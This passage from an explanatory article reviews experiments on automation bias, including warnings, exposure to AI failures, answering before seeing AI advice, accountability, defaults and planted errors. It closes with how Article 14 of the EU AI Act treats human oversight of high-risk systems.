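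Afterwards, the students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%. Their estimate was closer to the true 17% than either other group's, yet they had followed wrong labels most often. They may have worked out the rate too late, or known it without knowing which pictures to doubt. Either way, a correct p protects less than the inequality implies if the errors are concentrated in one kind of case.

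The second and third experiments tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In the second, with 198 people, the warning cut mistakes on the mislabelled pictures from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with 243 people, the mistake rate was 35% without the warning and 32% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in the third experiment who had no AI got only 4% of the same pictures wrong. Across the two experiments combined, the warning reduced mistakes by about 8 percentage points, which is a worthwhile gain from one sentence, but most of the harm remained.

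Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning stopped people from picking up the AI's bias. In the third experiment, after the AI was gone, people who had read the warning made mistakes on 15% of these pictures, compared with 24% for those who hadn't read it and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that the warning reduced mistakes.

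The warnings had no obvious downside. In the first experiment, students who read about errors did no worse on the pictures the AI had labelled correctly.

### Letting people see the system fail

People may be more convinced that a system makes errors if they have seen it fail than if they have only read about its failures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw rare failures by the aid during training.

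People who had experienced failures during training checked more of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, but checking was still incomplete, and the researchers found clear evidence of complacency. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less, but many people checked too little without making that mistake.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained another 24 people on a similar simulation in a companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Some experienced the aid missing faults, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses relied less on the aid's alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they checked its diagnoses no more than the others did and made about as many commission errors. With so few people, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

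If the same is true of language models, a lawyer who has caught an invented case might look up every case from then on but still not check the quotations. Training would have to include each kind of error that matters.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can still reduce a bias without preventing it, and practice that includes failures may help more than ordinary practice, which with a good system mostly consists of watching it succeed. But people also have to notice the failures. In Beck and colleagues' annotation task, starting with three wrong claims did not make people any better at catching later ones.

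### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. The best-known trial of these is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people. To make the meal in each photo healthier, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

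Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient and how often they picked the wrong one the AI suggested.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
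| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

Forcing also made almost no difference over all the meals. People did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but only one point better overall, so they must have done about five points worse where it was right. That is a rough inference from adjusted averages, and a five-point gap could be due to chance, but it is consistent with forcing making people reject good advice too. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64.

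Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of answering before seeing AI advice, without any other measure. GPT-4 had drafted the advice. The participants were trainee teachers at a Chinese university, and 148 of them worked with the advice. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations matched the answer that a panel of experts had chosen, and half contained a plausible error.

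When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. They copied the misleading recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other group. When the advice was good, the two groups were right 65.2% and 66.2% of the time, respectively.

The one-point loss on good advice may not be real, but it would matter a lot in ordinary use, where most advice is good. Taking both figures at face value, answering first pays only if more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong:

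16.2 × e = 1.0 × (1 − e), so e ≈ 5.8%

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The true break-even could be much higher or lower, because the trial was too small to measure the effect on good advice precisely. Its results are consistent with anything from a small gain to a loss of roughly 12 points. The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally serious and leaves out the time it takes to answer twice.

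Doctors did not benefit in the same way. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

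Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Overall, answering first did not help. In the last block, this group got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The pictures in that block also didn't match the sounds, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The participants who answered first were about as accurate on their own at the end as at the start, but they had become less confident in their answers and gave up some of the right ones after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

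So answering first can help people notice a disagreement, but it doesn't ensure that they resolve it correctly. The trainee teachers could go back to the written scenario for evidence. The doctors could replay the recording, but if they were unsure what they had heard the first time, hearing it again may not have made them much surer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs also failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, in this case about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

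### Considering the opposite

"Considering the opposite" means looking for reasons why an answer might be wrong or a different one might be right. It is a natural remedy for hindsight bias, because the bias seems to grow when people can easily explain the answer they were given and don't try to explain any other.

The traveller who reads that three months' validity comfortably covers a tourist stay could ask why a country might want six. One possible reason is that visitors fall ill or miss flights, and the authorities don't want their passports to expire before they leave. The traveller is then less sure that three months is enough and sees more point in opening the consulate's page. The exercise could also backfire, because a traveller who can't think of a reason for a six-month rule may become even surer that the answer is three.

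Designers have tried considering the opposite on AI output, but not as a test of hindsight bias. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype for ophthalmologists who screen eye images with an AI's help. It combines this technique with two others, one of which is having doctors justify their decisions. The study examined what ophthalmologists thought of the prototype, and its title suggests that lack of time is one obstacle.

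In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. This is similar to considering the opposite but doesn't ask for reasons why the plan is wrong. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

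People who answered the "what if" question accepted flawed work most often, and people who looked for assumptions accepted it least often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce over-reliance.

Their second analysis casts doubt on this. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, they found that the odds of judging the work accurately were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise. The two analyses point in opposite directions, so the trial is not a good reason to adopt either exercise. Users rated the "what if" question as more helpful, which is another warning about asking users what works.

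### Making people answer for the result

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors with an automated aid when they expect to account for their work. People accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

The inequality suggests why this might work. The travel agent's employee had no reason to make a check that costs $10 when a wrong passport rule would cost them only $100. The check becomes worthwhile for the employee once they bear at least $250 of the loss. A manager who asks employees to explain their mistakes may raise their loss to that level without fining anyone.

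What people are held accountable for can affect how they check AI outputs. An employee who must account for how many customers they served in a day has a reason to check less. Someone who is blamed for every AI error they miss, but never for rejecting good work, has a reason to reject too much.

Accountability also doesn't help people who have no doubts about the AI's output. The lawyers who filed invented quotations did so even though the court could fine them. A reward for accuracy doesn't always have the same effect as accountability, since the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no meaningful difference. Perhaps having to explain a decision makes people think about how they reached it, while a bonus depends only on the outcome.

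### Choosing what people see by default

A default can determine whether people see AI advice at all. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) presents an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants made several decisions designed to trigger known biases. One group had no AI, one could choose to open a chatbot, one got the chatbot's advice by default, and one got a chatbot that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

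According to BIT's summary, the third group saw advice automatically, but according to its description of the method, they had to send the chatbot a message before they could answer. If the second description is right, the experiment tested compulsory use as much as a default.

In one decision, people imagined they had booked a hotel meeting room and were then offered a better one for free. Some had paid the full price of the first room, and others only a small deposit. In another, they imagined they were taxi drivers who had taken the route with the better record and now had to choose a route for the next trip. Some had arrived on time, and others late. The first two rows show how many percentage points more often people chose the worse option if they had paid in full or arrived late.

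| | No AI | On request | By default | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of money already spent | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Effect of a bad result | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Median time to finish | 5 min 59 s | 7 min 20 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |
| Share who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

Only the group shown advice by default differed significantly from the group with no AI on these two decisions. The taxi decision is more interesting because judging a choice by how it turned out is closely related to hindsight bias, and an AI's advice can apparently weaken that habit.

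But the advice in both cases was good, so people did better by following it, whether or not they checked it. The advice was poor in a third decision, where people chose between magazine subscriptions. Some saw an extra option that was clearly worse than one of the others. Such a decoy can make the better option look more attractive than it is. The chatbot sometimes pointed out the trick and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote, and people who got its advice by default became more susceptible to the decoy.

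The default therefore seems to have increased the chatbot's influence without making people more critical of it. The chatbot that encouraged reflection did little to reduce the biases in the table, though people who used it gave more consistent answers to a pair of moral dilemmas.

The compulsory conversations also added nearly four minutes to a six-minute task, and about a third of the people in those two groups gave up. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI, and BIT acknowledges that some of the effects could shrink or reverse under worst-case assumptions about who left. When everyone later faced similar decisions without the AI, involving money already spent and decoys, the groups no longer differed significantly.

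A default aimed at checking could instead open the source beside the AI's answer. BIT's experiment can't show whether that would help, because it didn't record whether anyone checked the advice.

### Planting errors and giving feedback

Airport baggage screeners, like people who review a good AI's outputs, almost never see what they are looking for. One solution is software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

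An employer could do the same with AI drafts. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious mistake, and the employer plants mistakes in another 40. Now 50 drafts are wrong and 950 are right, so if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold for objecting falls from 99:1 to 19:1. Reviewers also learn about every planted mistake they miss, whereas they might never hear about most of the real ones.

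Planting mistakes in drafts could counteract both boredom and unjustified optimism. It might also interrupt a routine of approving everything, since a reviewer who learns they missed a planted mistake has a new reason to read the next draft.

Planting mistakes has drawbacks that follow from the same arithmetic. A reviewer who objects more readily will also object to more drafts that are right. The employer must remove every planted mistake before the drafts go out. If the employer stops planting mistakes, the threshold returns to 99 to 1, and it is reasonable for reviewers to relax again. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted mistakes without getting better at finding real ones, much as people in the companion experiment learned to watch for missed alarms but not for wrong diagnoses.

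Anthropic's permission-prompt study gave each tester only one planted error, so it could not show whether feedback would have made people more careful with the next one.

An organisation can also leave routine approvals to an automated check and save its reviewers for rare or serious cases, provided someone measures what the check misses.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made one of these remedies a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in areas such as education, credit scoring and hiring. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

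Under the Act's original text, this would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They warn that providers may treat their duty under the Act as just telling overseers that the bias exists. Experiments give good reason to worry about this, since the general warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment had little effect while people were using the AI, and hindsight bias has persisted even in people who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

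Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. Because it requires oversight to be effective, they think providers should have to take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. But the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes of this bias, such as workload. The Act's requirement that deployers assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers share the duty to make overseers aware of the bias.

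Enforcing either reading would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased, and in areas such as hiring, people may disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at how quickly overseers approved each case, though a fast approval could mean either inattention or an easy case.

The duty could also lead providers to overcorrect. To show that it has dealt with automation bias, a provider might design its system to make users doubt its output. Users would then reject some correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people the decisions affect, such as a job applicant whom the system had rightly recommended.

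Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. Where the right answers are known, planting errors among correct outputs would be a fairly cheap way to run such a test, and would show whether overseers were rejecting too many outputs or too few.
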